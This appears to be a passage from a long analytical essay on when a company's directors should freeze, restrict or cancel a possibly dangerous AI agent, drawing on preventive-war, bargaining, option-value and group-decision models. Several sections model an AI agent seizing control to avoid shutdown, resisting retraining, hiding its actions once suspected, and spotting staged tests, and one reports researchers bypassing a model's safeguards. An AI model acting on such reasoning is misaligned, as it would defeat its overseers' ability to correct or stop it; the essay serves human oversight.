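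### Iraq in 2003

The most serious objection to preventive action is that the threat may not exist. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a model by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that explains how such mistakes happen.

Debs and Monteiro argue that shifts in power large and fast enough to risk war almost always come from a decision to build up military strength. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military, and the United States never saw them as security threats. A nuclear programme could cause such a shift, but it takes years to produce a weapon. A stronger state that can see the programme can threaten to destroy it before the weapon is ready, and a rival that expects this won't start one. A build-up that everyone can see should therefore never lead to war, but one that a state might be hiding can.

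This uncertainty can cause a war whether or not the rival is building anything. According to Kocher, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Bush administration believed he had a nuclear programme, but he did not. Denials couldn't settle the matter, because a government with a secret programme would deny it just as firmly as one without.

People still dispute how well the case fits the model. One reader replied to Kocher that a CIA official had told the administration in 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, so the administration wasn't really uncertain and the war was plain aggression. Kocher thought the official's story inconclusive, since the administration might have suspected that its source inside the regime was a double agent. The political scientist David Lake made nearly the opposite objection, that everyone in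 the administration was completely convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. Another reader pointed out that several senior officials had wanted to attack Iraq since the late 1990s. Whichever account is right, some of the people judging whether the evidence justified a war already favoured one.

The manufacturer's directors would make the same kind of mistake if they cancelled a harmless agent, but nobody would die as a result. So they can accept a lower threshold for acting than a government considering an invasion.

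Under the model, the directors might also avoid that mistake if they can see every new permission and password the agent acquires, because they can then refuse the worrying ones long before anyone proposes cancelling it. They are better placed to monitor the agent than weapons inspectors were to monitor Iraq, because the company runs the systems in which the agent would be gaining power. But some of the agent's growing power does not come from decisions the directors could deter. Its supplier may release a better version, and employees may give it more work because it does the work well.

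### What could bind an AI system

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and vastly stronger ones would have no need to bargain. He expects commitment problems to be severe between these extremes, because AI can improve in sudden jumps and may increasingly improve itself.

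Some of the most natural bargains would also change the balance of power. Persuading an AI system to accept an off-switch would weaken it, while letting it improve itself a little would make it slightly stronger. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the territory will win the next fight. Compromising doesn't help much, because even a small concession affects what each side can demand next.

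Mohseni models this choice over two periods. In the first, people and an AI make a deal to share what they produce. People can then halt the transition to more capable and independent AI, which preserves that deal, or let it go ahead and accept whatever deal the stronger AI will make. They halt if the later deal would leave them worse off. If they would halt at some level of AI independence, they would also halt at any higher level. The same is true of the AI's bargaining power and of how much people would lose in a conflict.

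Suppose each side gets 5 under the first deal. Letting the AI grow would raise the total to 20, but the AI would then be strong enough to keep 17, leaving people with 3. People therefore stop it from growing, and both sides stay at 5. If the AI could commit beforehand to leaving people 6, they would be better off letting it grow, and it would keep 14. Without a credible promise, people end up with 1 less than they would have under that commitment, and the AI with 9 less.

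People may halt an AI even if it cares about them. In Mohseni's computed example, they halt it in most of the possible later situations if it doesn't care about them at all, and in even more if it cares moderately. Such an AI gives people a better first deal, so they have more to protect. They let it continue only when it is almost perfectly aligned with them.

It is unclear what could make an AI system's promise credible. One proposal would give AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts, so that they would gain from continuing to trade with people. Mohseni objects that this works only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking its word, which stops being true once the AI no longer needs people. Another AI could enforce the agreement, but then people would depend on the enforcer's goodwill. A constraint built into the AI would be a form of alignment, which the bargain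 was supposed to replace.

Any such device also has to hold against a party that may later be smart enough to get around it. Mohseni therefore recommends building it while people can still halt the transition, because its terms are themselves a bargain and will reflect who is stronger at the time. For the manufacturer, the closest thing to a binding promise may be a permission that expires every quarter unless the directors renew it. The directors would not have to trust the agent, as long as they could still manage if they let the permission lapse.

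### Whether a threat to halt makes the agent move sooner

An agent that expects people to stop it may act before they can. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a reward of 1 in every period it keeps running. It values a reward in the next period at 99% of the same reward now. People have a fixed probability of shutting it down in each period. The agent can also seize control, for a one-time deduction from its reward, after which nobody can stop it.

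If there is no risk of shutdown, the agent never gains by seizing control. If people shut it down with probability 0.1% in each period, it gains if its loss from attacking is below 8. At 1% the limit rises to about 49, and at 5% to 82. A greater threat of shutdown therefore gives this agent more reason to attack. Saklakov also proves that there can be no stable peace if the agent would lose nothing by attacking, because rational people who knew this would shut it down first. An agent has no reason to attack if it counts harming people as a large enough loss.

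These results depend on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ended in shutdown, an agent facing a 1% risk of shutdown would need at least a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. In the model, the agent's chances also stay the same over time, so it attacks either immediately or never, whereas an agent that is gradually gaining leverage has a reason to wait.

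Suppose an agent that will seek control whatever people do would succeed 30% of the time now, or 90% of the time next year if nobody stops it first. It will wait unless it thinks people are more than two-thirds likely to stop it in the meantime. If they would stop it half the time, it waits, and its overall chance of success is 45%. If they would stop it 70% of the time, it attacks now and succeeds 30% of the time. The threat of being stopped has then provoked an attack, but people are much safer than if they had left the agent alone, because it would have waited and succeeded 90% of the time.

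The threat of cancellation does more harm with an agent that only wants to keep running, because it creates a motive the agent did not have before. The overseers usually can't tell which kind of agent they have. Making the threat depend on something the agent can control probably helps. If the manufacturer will keep the agent as long as it stays within its authority, an agent that only wants to keep running does best by staying within it. A threat to cancel it at some random date would give it no reason to do so.

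### An agent is not a state

The agent differs from a state in several ways, most of which favour acting over bargaining. The manufacturer has a contract for the agent's services and can end it without the agent's consent. Abbink and colleagues mention the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that preemptive war can be self-defence but preventive war can't, because being able to attack doesn't imply an intention to. This is a strong objection to bombing a country but a much weaker one to cancelling software, at least if the software has no interests that count morally.

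The directors have the same legal right to end the agent's contract in the fifth quarter as they had in the first, but their bargaining position is far worse because it is now harder for them to do without the agent.

The people who run an AI system can also retrain it to change its aims, an option states don't have with their rivals. If retraining reliably worked, there would be little left to bargain about, but confirming that it worked is as hard as confirming that honesty training did. An agent that wants to keep its current aims might resist retraining for the same reason it would resist being shut down.

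Overseers can test an agent by running copies of it in a staged situation where breaking a promise would benefit them. Nobody could have tested a state such as the Kaiser's Germany this way. If the copies break the promise, that is important evidence against trusting the agent, but if they keep it, they may only have noticed that the situation was staged. An AI system's promise is weaker than a state's in one respect, because the supplier may replace the version that made it within months.

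The manufacturer may do better to bargain with the supplier. In Mohseni's account, if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, the bargain is with whoever controls it. A supplier has assets, a reputation and other customers, and a court can hold it to a contract. The directors could ask it to announce updates 60 days ahead, keep the old version available, and hand over all purchasing records on request. They should ask while they can still threaten to switch suppliers, because a supplier they can't replace has little reason to agree.

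## Taking early steps that can be undone

Besides cancelling the agent or leaving it alone, the manufacturer's directors can let it continue its present work but give it no new permissions until the next review. This is a *reversible step*, a restriction they can lift with little harm done if the suspicion proves wrong. The agent keeps working, so the review team keeps learning about it, and meanwhile it gains leverage more slowly or not at all. The directors can act later, on better evidence, and still have a good chance of success.

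### Two kinds of irreversibility

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed it the same year. Economists first applied it to decisions about wild land.

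Suppose a dam in a wild valley would be worth 60. If the valley stays wild, it is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and a one-year survey will show which. Building now is better than never building, which brings 50 on average. But if waiting a year takes only 5 off the dam's value, the government does better to wait for the survey, then keep the valley if it is worth 100 and otherwise build a dam worth 55. Waiting is then worth 77.5 on average. Without the survey, it would be worth only 55, so the quasi-option value is 22.5. If the government could cheaply remove the dam and get the valley back, it would have little reason to wait.

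The directors have a reason to wait for more evidence before cancelling the agent, because cancelling may be permanent, for instance if the supplier then deletes everything the agent has stored about the company. But dismissing the last two employees who can run purchasing by hand is also close to permanent. The directors should therefore delay the dismissals and restrict the agent early, even on weak evidence.

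It isn't obvious which consideration is stronger. Sims, an economist, notes that the irreversible costs of environmental policy often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage, and re-examines this for damage from an avoidable tipping point. An agent's point of no return is more like a tipping point than slow pollution. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action. The manufacturer is closer to the second situation, because it learns little from each review and its margin for a shutdown is already shrinking.

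The prospect of better information does not always justify more caution now. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that it does so for every kind of information only if the decision-maker's preferences belong to a restricted class. So the directors should work out whether it does in their own case.

### What a hold is worth

In the three-date example, the best plan was to wait and act on the first warning, with an expected loss of 12.0. Part of that loss came from acting late, because a move succeeds with probability 0.9 at the first date but only 0.7 at the second.

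Suppose the directors can impose a hold for one period that keeps the chance at 0.9. After a warning, the expected loss from moving is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 15 instead of 25. After a quiet period they lift the hold, and their expected loss is 5.9, as before. The plan's expected loss is then 0.32 × 15 + 0.68 × 5.9 = 8.8. The hold lowers the expected loss by 3.2, so the directors should accept a loss of up to 3.2 to have it. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) values any added option this way, by how much it raises the decision-maker's expected utility.

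The hold is worth more when the chance of success would otherwise fall quickly. When that chance was only 0.3 at the second date, the directors did best to act at once, with an expected loss of 18.0. With a hold, they can wait for the monitor, and their expected loss is again 8.8. The hold is therefore worth using if it adds no more than 9.2 to their expected loss.

The loss from a hold depends on how much of the agent's work it stops. If the false-alarm loss of 20 stands for five years of the agent's services, switching the agent off for a quarter loses only about 1, but the monitor can't observe it during that time. Unless the team found something new in the old records, the directors would then face the same choice with the same 20% suspicion, and would have lost 1 for nothing. They need a hold that limits what the agent can gain but lets it keep doing things that might expose it.

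### Restrictions that make good behaviour informative

A restriction can also improve the evidence. We learn little from clean reviews of a patient agent, because it behaves well until it has more leverage. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes the same problem between states. A weak state has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever it wants. A hostile one has an extra reason to cooperate, because grabbing power early would provoke opposition and could end its rise. In the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the international order, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way.

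*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment, well short of war. This makes it less rewarding for the rising state to cooperate dishonestly.

Suppose a hostile rising state can seize something worth 4 now, which would reveal its aims and end its rise, or behave well and take 10 once it is strong. It waits, and looks just like a friendly state. Now suppose its rival contains it a little, however well it behaves, which reduces the later prize to 3. The hostile state now does better by seizing the 4, which reveals its aims while it is still weak. A state that keeps cooperating under containment is therefore probably friendly. Even if only half of hostile states gave up waiting, a hostile state would be half as likely as a friendly one to keep cooperating, so continued cooperation would lower the probability that a state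 is hostile from 20% to 11%. Without containment, that probability would stay at 20%, because hostile states would all cooperate too.

In Yoder's model, these signals are informative enough to keep the declining state from starting a preventive war, even when power shifts a great deal. The drawback is that the declining state also slightly contains friendly states.

This is a reason to restrict the manufacturer's agent even while it behaves well, but it conflicts with keeping the hold short. An agent that knows the restriction will end next month still expects to get the 10, so it can wait. Containment makes a hostile agent reveal itself only by lowering what it can eventually gain. The directors might therefore combine a lasting rule that no system approves its own payments with a temporary freeze on everything else.

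*Putting Yourself Out There*, by Schram and Yoder, models a rising side that chooses how much to grab and a declining side that can respond with anything from inaction to full war. In the model, the availability of limited responses prevents war and lets the rising side show its preferences credibly by holding back. Schram and Yoder see this as contradicting the common argument that incomplete information often leads to mistaken preventive wars. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the 2003 Iraq war, though the years of sanctions and inspections before it may have been a poor version of what the model requires.

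Historical support is limited. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder's 2013 dissertation, examines four cases, including Britain's response to a rising Germany in the 1890s. The cases largely fit the theory, but leaders mostly didn't realise they could learn anything from containment. The dissertation also describes the opposite method of withdrawing from one region and watching what the rising state does there. Similarly, the directors could loosen their checks on office supplies, where the agent can do little damage, and see whether it stays within its authority.

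I am less sure how well any of this applies to AI. A state's leaders notice that containment has made waiting less attractive and adjust their plans. An AI agent may not weigh its prospects that way, and if it does, it may recognise the unguarded office supplies as a test.

### Which step to take first

The manufacturer could take the following steps, roughly from the cheapest and easiest to undo to the most disruptive.

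| Step | Loss if the agent is harmless | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze new permissions | Some convenience | A director's approval |
| Keep trained people who can do the work | Their wages | Moving them to other work |
| Pause expansion into new departments | The savings expected there | Restarting the rollout |
| Suspend part of the agent's work | Slower and dearer work by hand | Handing the tasks back |
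| Withdraw the agent but keep the contract | All its services for a time | Reconnecting and retesting it |

The first two steps support each other. A freeze stops the agent from gaining access, but employees can still forget how to do the work it already does. And trained employees are of limited use if the agent keeps taking on tasks they have never done.

OpenAI took a step of the third kind on 28 September 2026, when it halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns, as reported in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Pausing a rollout disappoints customers, but it is much easier than taking a system away from people who have already built their work around it.

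If the directors partially suspend the agent by taking back one product line for a month, they also find out whether people can still run that line. Withdrawal tests this more thoroughly but, like any complete switch-off, it stops the directors from gathering more evidence about how the agent behaves.

The directors don't always have to start at the top of the table. A freeze is of little use against an agent that can create its own credentials, and if they have only weeks to act, there may be no time to train anyone.

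### What courts do while a case is pending

Courts have long dealt with a version of this problem. A trial may take a year, and by then one side may have demolished the building in dispute. So a judge can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until the court decides the case. In the United States, the party asking for it generally has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest.

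In 1986 the American judge Richard Posner wrote part of this as a formula. If P is the probability that the party asking for the injunction is right, the judge should grant the injunction when P times the harm from wrongly refusing it exceeds (1 − P) times the harm from wrongly granting it. This has the same form as the now-or-never rule for cancelling the agent, but the judge counts only the harm that the final judgment can't repair. A temporary order usually does much less of this irreparable harm than a permanent one.

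The manufacturer can justify a temporary freeze on the agent's permissions at a lower level of suspicion than cancelling requires. With L at 100, the directors' suspicion stayed below the threshold for cancelling in all six quarters. Suppose a quarter's freeze costs them 1 if the agent is harmless and keeps a move's chance of success from falling. In the third quarter, the freeze would hold that chance at 85% instead of letting it drop to 60%, which is worth 25 if the agent is dangerous. By Posner's formula, the freeze needs a suspicion of only 1/26, or about 4%, and the directors' suspicion is already 8%. If they keep the freeze and the evidence comes in as before, their suspicion reaches 30% in the fifth quarter. The threshold for cancelling is still 19%, so they cancel, with an 85% chance of success instead of 30%.

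The formula slightly overstates the value of the freeze, because keeping the window open helps only if the directors later use it. The freeze also has to work, and freezing permissions alone would probably preserve only part of the 25.

Courts also limit the damage a temporary order can do. In US federal courts, a restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Whoever asks for an order usually has to put up money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be unjustified. A company can easily set an expiry date for a freeze on an AI system. It could also pay a department for the work it loses to a mistaken freeze, which might make the department's managers less likely to resist freezes.

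### The suspension of June 2026

A partial restriction on an AI system is possible only if somebody has built the means for it beforehand. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its two newest models, Anthropic received a US government order to block all foreign users, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to keep the models on for Americans alone, so it shut both off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

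The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version, and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described the bypass only verbally. The company added that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

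Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested the Amazon findings on other models, several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order did little to keep people from getting dangerous abilities. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its models back. Perez notes that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis.

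Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored that model worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government early access to major new models, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

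The suspension was reversible, but not completely. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Anthropic's commitments to the government remain in place after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

Probably no one needed a full withdrawal to learn what they learned from the suspension. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and the government could have checked this while Fable 5 stayed available. The staged return was better designed, because users with a strong claim to access got it back first and the rest followed after a specific fix. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully sets out when a stopped system may resume.

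### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No incident prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

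Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run adds less than six weeks to the time available to act, because its other research continued and also makes later models more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but it would still be a small fraction of the six weeks.

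A measure that looks smaller may have more effect. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If it did this for every model from now on, the group's model predicts that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The rule slows the process that speeds up progress, and does so again with each new model. The manufacturer's directors can make the mistake of leaving such a process alone if they freeze the agent's permissions while the supplier keeps improving it and managers keep sending it more work.

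The estimate in days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Stolen model weights can't be recalled, so six weeks of security work could matter far more than two days' delay. But outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. The post says some date probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus would be illegal, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

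In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. They disagree largely about how fast people can learn to make AI safe. If it takes years, a six-week hold will end long before people know how to do it.

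### How temporary steps go wrong

A hold can become permanent because nobody has to justify keeping it. In the three-date example, the hold was worth at most 3.2. The company loses 1 each quarter the hold stays in place, so by the fourth quarter it has lost more than the hold was worth, and after five years it has lost as much as it would have from a false alarm. Long pauses also need an aim. The question "a pause toward what, exactly?" comes from a National University of Singapore commentary on Anthropic's call for a pause.

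Other holds lapse without anyone noticing. A new manager restores one of the agent's permissions to clear a backlog, or the employee who could run purchasing by hand resigns. The directors then wait for a warning, believing that a move still works 90% of the time. If the chance has fallen to 30%, their plan has an expected loss of 18.4 instead of the 8.8 they assumed, which is slightly worse than cancelling at the start. To guard against this, the engineers could try to use a frozen permission each month, and the employees could run purchasing by hand for a morning.

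A freeze can also alert the agent that somebody suspects it. An agent that wants to keep its leverage might then hide more of what it does, or use that leverage before the next restriction. The directors can reduce this risk by freezing every system's permissions on fixed dates, so that the agent can't infer suspicion from a freeze. They can also start with steps that don't involve the agent, such as training employees.

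Finally, directors might extend a hold just to put off an unpleasant decision. Suppose a warning during the first hold raises their suspicion to 50%. They can act now, at an expected loss of 15, or extend the hold for another quarter and decide then. A second warning would raise their suspicion to 80%, and a quarter without one would lower it to 20%. But while the hold keeps the chance of success at 0.9, the threshold for acting is 18%, so they would act in either case. Extending the hold can't change what they do, so it is worth nothing to them even if the delay causes no loss.

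## Why groups act late, and when they do not

Directors who extend a hold for one more quarter may just be avoiding an unpleasant decision. But a group whose members are all brave and attentive can also act too late, because each has a sensible reason to let somebody else go first.

### Leaving it to someone else

Suppose ten managers at the manufacturer have each noticed that the agent is exceeding its authority. One report to the board would protect them all, but whoever makes it will spend weeks answering questions and annoy the finance chief. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this the volunteer's dilemma.

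Let b be what each manager gains if at least one of them reports, and c what the person who reports loses by doing so. A manager who reports gets b − c for certain. A manager who keeps quiet gets b if anyone else reports, and nothing otherwise. If each manager keeps quiet with probability q, the other N − 1 all keep quiet with probability q^(N−1), so keeping quiet is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. Managers will sometimes report and sometimes not only if both choices are worth the same:

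b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)).

This gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N managers keep quiet is q^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If c is half of b, two managers will each report half the time, and nobody reports in 25% of cases. With ten managers, each reports only 7% of the time, and nobody reports in 46% of cases. As the group grows, the chance that nobody reports rises toward a limit of 50%.

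The dilemma has other equilibria, such as one in which everyone knows that the purchasing manager will report. Nobody else then needs to, and the board always hears about the problem. So a large group fails to report mainly when nobody knows whose job it is. The directors can check for this by asking each manager privately who would report a problem. If the managers name one another, the board may never hear from any of them.

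Experiments support only part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017) that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as Diekmann's formula predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, while the formula predicts that it should rise. If even a few people act out of conscience or by mistake, a large group is likely to contain one of them.

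A dictator's allies may have a similar problem. In Svolik's model, they lose control because they have become too weak to threaten a coup, but strong allies sometimes fail to resist too. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) is about why coalitions that could push back against a dictator do not. One possible explanation is free-riding. If the army and the ruling party could each stop the dictator, each can leave the other to take the risk.

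Coup attempts since 1946 fit this explanation. The army and the ruling party's leaders each attempted fewer coups where the other side was strong. Party leaders were also more likely to attempt one where the army relied heavily on armoured vehicles, which make a military coup harder because they are slow and conspicuous in a city. Where this reliance was one standard deviation higher, a party coup was 12% more likely, as we would expect if party leaders no longer counted on the generals.

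Fear of rivals could explain part of the pattern, since officers may hold back because they expect a strong party to side with the dictator. This fear explains the finding about vehicles less well, because tanks hinder soldiers who attempt a coup but not soldiers who defend the palace. Counts of coup attempts also leave out quieter resistance, such as withholding information or working slowly.

The manufacturer wants several people who can each revoke the agent's credentials on their own, so that someone can still do it when one of them is away. This arrangement is less safe than it looks if each person assumes that one of the others is watching the agent.

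### Silence as evidence

People also wait because they want to learn what the others know. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale modelled this with investors in 1994. An investor who commits money reveals encouraging information about the prospects, so each prefers to let the others go first. If few people invest at the start, the rest take this as bad news, and investment can stop even when the prospects are good.

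Directors can talk themselves out of acting in the same way. Suppose two directors each investigate the agent privately, and both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. An investigation turns up something worrying 80% of the time if the agent is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is harmless. If both directors find something worrying, each raises their estimate to 50%, but their combined findings would justify 80%.

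At the next meeting, each director waits for the other to speak. If each thinks a worried colleague would speak up half the time, the silence lowers both estimates to 40%. A second silent meeting lowers them to 32%. Both directors have reasoned correctly from what they saw, but their estimates are now further from what they would be if the two had told each other what they knew.

This kind of delay should be shorter if the directors can see that they are running out of time to act, because they then lose more by spending another meeting listening. A typical sign of this delay is that the directors keep asking one another in private what they think of the agent, but nobody puts it on the agenda.

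Other people have already made up their minds but keep quiet. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to publicly express views they don't hold. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part.

Suppose all ten managers would like to suspend the agent. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten speak. Now suppose the second manager is slightly more timid and will speak only after two others have. The first manager objects, nobody follows, and the board concludes that the other nine are happy with the agent.

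The managers' private opinions are the same in both cases. That makes hidden doubts hard to detect from meeting minutes, though an anonymous survey might reveal them. It also means a group that has delayed for years can turn against an agent within a week if one person becomes a little bolder.

### How many votes it takes

A group whose rules require wide agreement can act late even when everybody speaks freely. Suppose five directors see the same evidence but would move against the agent at different levels of suspicion: 5%, 8%, 12%, 25% and 50%. In the manufacturer's table, suspicion roughly doubles every quarter while the chance of success falls, so the more votes the directors need, the later they act and the less likely they are to succeed.

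| Votes needed | Suspicion required | When they act | Chance that the move succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5% | Quarter 3 | 85% |
| 3 of 5 | 12% | Quarter 4 | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | Quarter 5 | 30% |
| 5 of 5 | 50% | Quarter 6 | 10% |

Letting any one director act would also cause many more false alarms. Chan, Lizzeri, Suen and Yariv analyse this tradeoff in *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (2018). In their model, a committee gathers information until enough members vote for one of two options. Requiring a supermajority makes the committee deliberate longer and decide more accurately than requiring a simple majority, which gives impatient members more influence.

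A supermajority rule is less attractive for the manufacturer than it is in that model, for two reasons. First, delay does harm in the model, but a correct decision still works whenever the committee reaches it, whereas the manufacturer may decide to act against the agent too late for the decision to work. Second, the model's committee needs the same wide agreement to accept a proposal or reject it, so a strict rule slows both decisions. The manufacturer needs no vote to leave the agent in place, so a strict rule delays only the decision to act against it.

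The company's statutes will show how many votes the directors need to act. But the directors may overlook informal vetoes, such as a habit of never acting on the payment system without the finance chief's consent.

### Warnings that sound like grudges

Sometimes a warning comes in time but nobody believes it. Political scientists have modelled this with a politician, a citizen and a watchdog such as a newspaper or an anti-corruption commission. The citizen likes the politician's policies but would vote the politician out for undermining democracy. The watchdog investigates the suspicious acts it sees. It may be honest, or it may be malicious and criticise the politician whatever it finds.

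Suppose there are 1,000 suspicious acts and one in ten is a real power grab (all numbers here are invented). Honest watchdogs handle 900 of the acts and malicious ones handle the other 100. An honest watchdog criticises 80% of the real grabs and 10% of the innocent acts under a lenient standard, but only 20% and 1% under a strict one.

| | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms from honest watchdogs | 153 | 26 |
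| Share of those that are correct | 47% | 69% |
| Criticisms from malicious watchdogs | 100 | 100 |
| Share of all criticisms that are correct | 32% | 22% |

The strict watchdog is right more often, but it speaks so rarely that most of the criticism citizens hear now comes from malicious watchdogs. If citizens remove a politician only when they think a power grab is at least 25% likely, they will act on criticism under the lenient standard and ignore it under the strict one. Politicians who expect citizens to ignore criticism will take every chance to grab power. In the model, even a small suspicion that a watchdog is malicious can have this effect if honest watchdogs are cautious enough.

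There is also an equilibrium in which any criticism leads to removal. Politicians then avoid anything that looks suspicious, so the only suspicious acts left are real power grabs, and criticism is always correct, even when a malicious watchdog makes it. If holding office is worth 1 and a successful grab adds b, a politician who is caught with probability q expects (1 − q)(1 + b) from trying. Trying is worse than behaving well if q is above b/(1 + b). If a grab is worth as much as the office itself, the watchdog must catch more than half of all attempts to deter them.

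Richard Nixon's allies said that the press and Congress were persecuting him over Watergate. In a July 1973 poll, only 17% of Americans agreed that the press was just out to get him, and he eventually resigned. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra called his failure to declare assets an honest mistake, and his lawyers called the anti-corruption commission biased. The constitutional court acquitted him in 2001 by eight to seven. The two cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they also differed in other ways, including the strength of the evidence and the age of the institutions.

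At the manufacturer, the purchasing manager whose team the agent replaced complains about it every week. The review team worries about its own reputation and mentions only its most serious findings. As a result, most complaints that reach the directors come from someone with an obvious grudge, and the directors may learn to discount all complaints. If colleagues respond to a warning mainly by discussing who gave it, the group probably has this problem.

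### Defenders who disagree about the danger

People who want the same thing may still disagree about how urgent the threat is. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes three groups among those who defend democracy against an elected government that is eroding it. Alarmists see an imminent threat and want extraordinary measures, such as a general strike, before it is too late. Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, and prefer ordinary opposition. Strategic alarmists share the alarmists' fears but avoid the most disruptive methods, because they doubt the public would support those methods.

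Turkish voters split this way in 2010, when the government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most were uncontroversial, but several made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Cautioners judged each amendment separately and supported the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists judged the package together with the government's earlier record and opposed it. Some strategic alarmists distrusted the government but voted yes, hoping to keep it on a democratic path.

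Such groups find it easier to agree once the threat is clear, but by then it may be too late. In the United States, Democrats in Congress disagreed in March 2025 over whether the Trump administration's actions justified forcing a government shutdown, and their Senate leader helped avoid one. In January 2026 they united in threatening a partial shutdown. Somer and McCoy attribute the change partly to a growing sense of danger among Democrats and their voters, but note that government supporters may see the same events as policies they wanted.

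Somer and McCoy count 25 countries that have gone through democratic backsliding since 1990. Only four returned to their original quality of democracy: Guatemala, Poland, Czechia and Sri Lanka. Of these, only Sri Lanka has stayed there for more than five years. Democracy is still eroding in nine countries. Six others began to recover but then declined again, and the remaining six have just started to recover.

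These figures are discouraging, but they don't measure how many countries failed because their defenders acted late. Like Perez's collection of AI harms, the list leaves out early successes, such as a country whose defenders stopped a would-be autocrat at the first attempt.

Raising the alarm early can also backfire. Voters who hear that an election is already lost may stay at home, as happened in Venezuela. Turkish opposition politicians therefore tell voters that elections are winnable, although in private they admit how unfair the elections have become. Somer and McCoy think this may have slowed the erosion of democracy, but it has not stopped it.

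In the manufacturer's case, one director might want to cancel the agent, another might want a normal audit, and a third might privately agree with the first but vote for the audit to keep the peace. The board could spend several meetings arguing about how alarmed to be without comparing the steps it could take.

### A leader the board does not want to fire

Boards also hesitate to remove chief executives. Large American companies fire only about 2% of them a year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor tested whether this rate makes sense for shareholders. In Taylor's model, a board gradually learns from profits how able its chief executive is, and it can replace a poor one at a cost.

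The model matches the low rate at which real boards fire people only if the average board behaves as if a replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor concludes that most of this apparent cost is entrenchment, meaning the directors' own reluctance, rather than a real loss to shareholders. The model predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3% without entrenchment.

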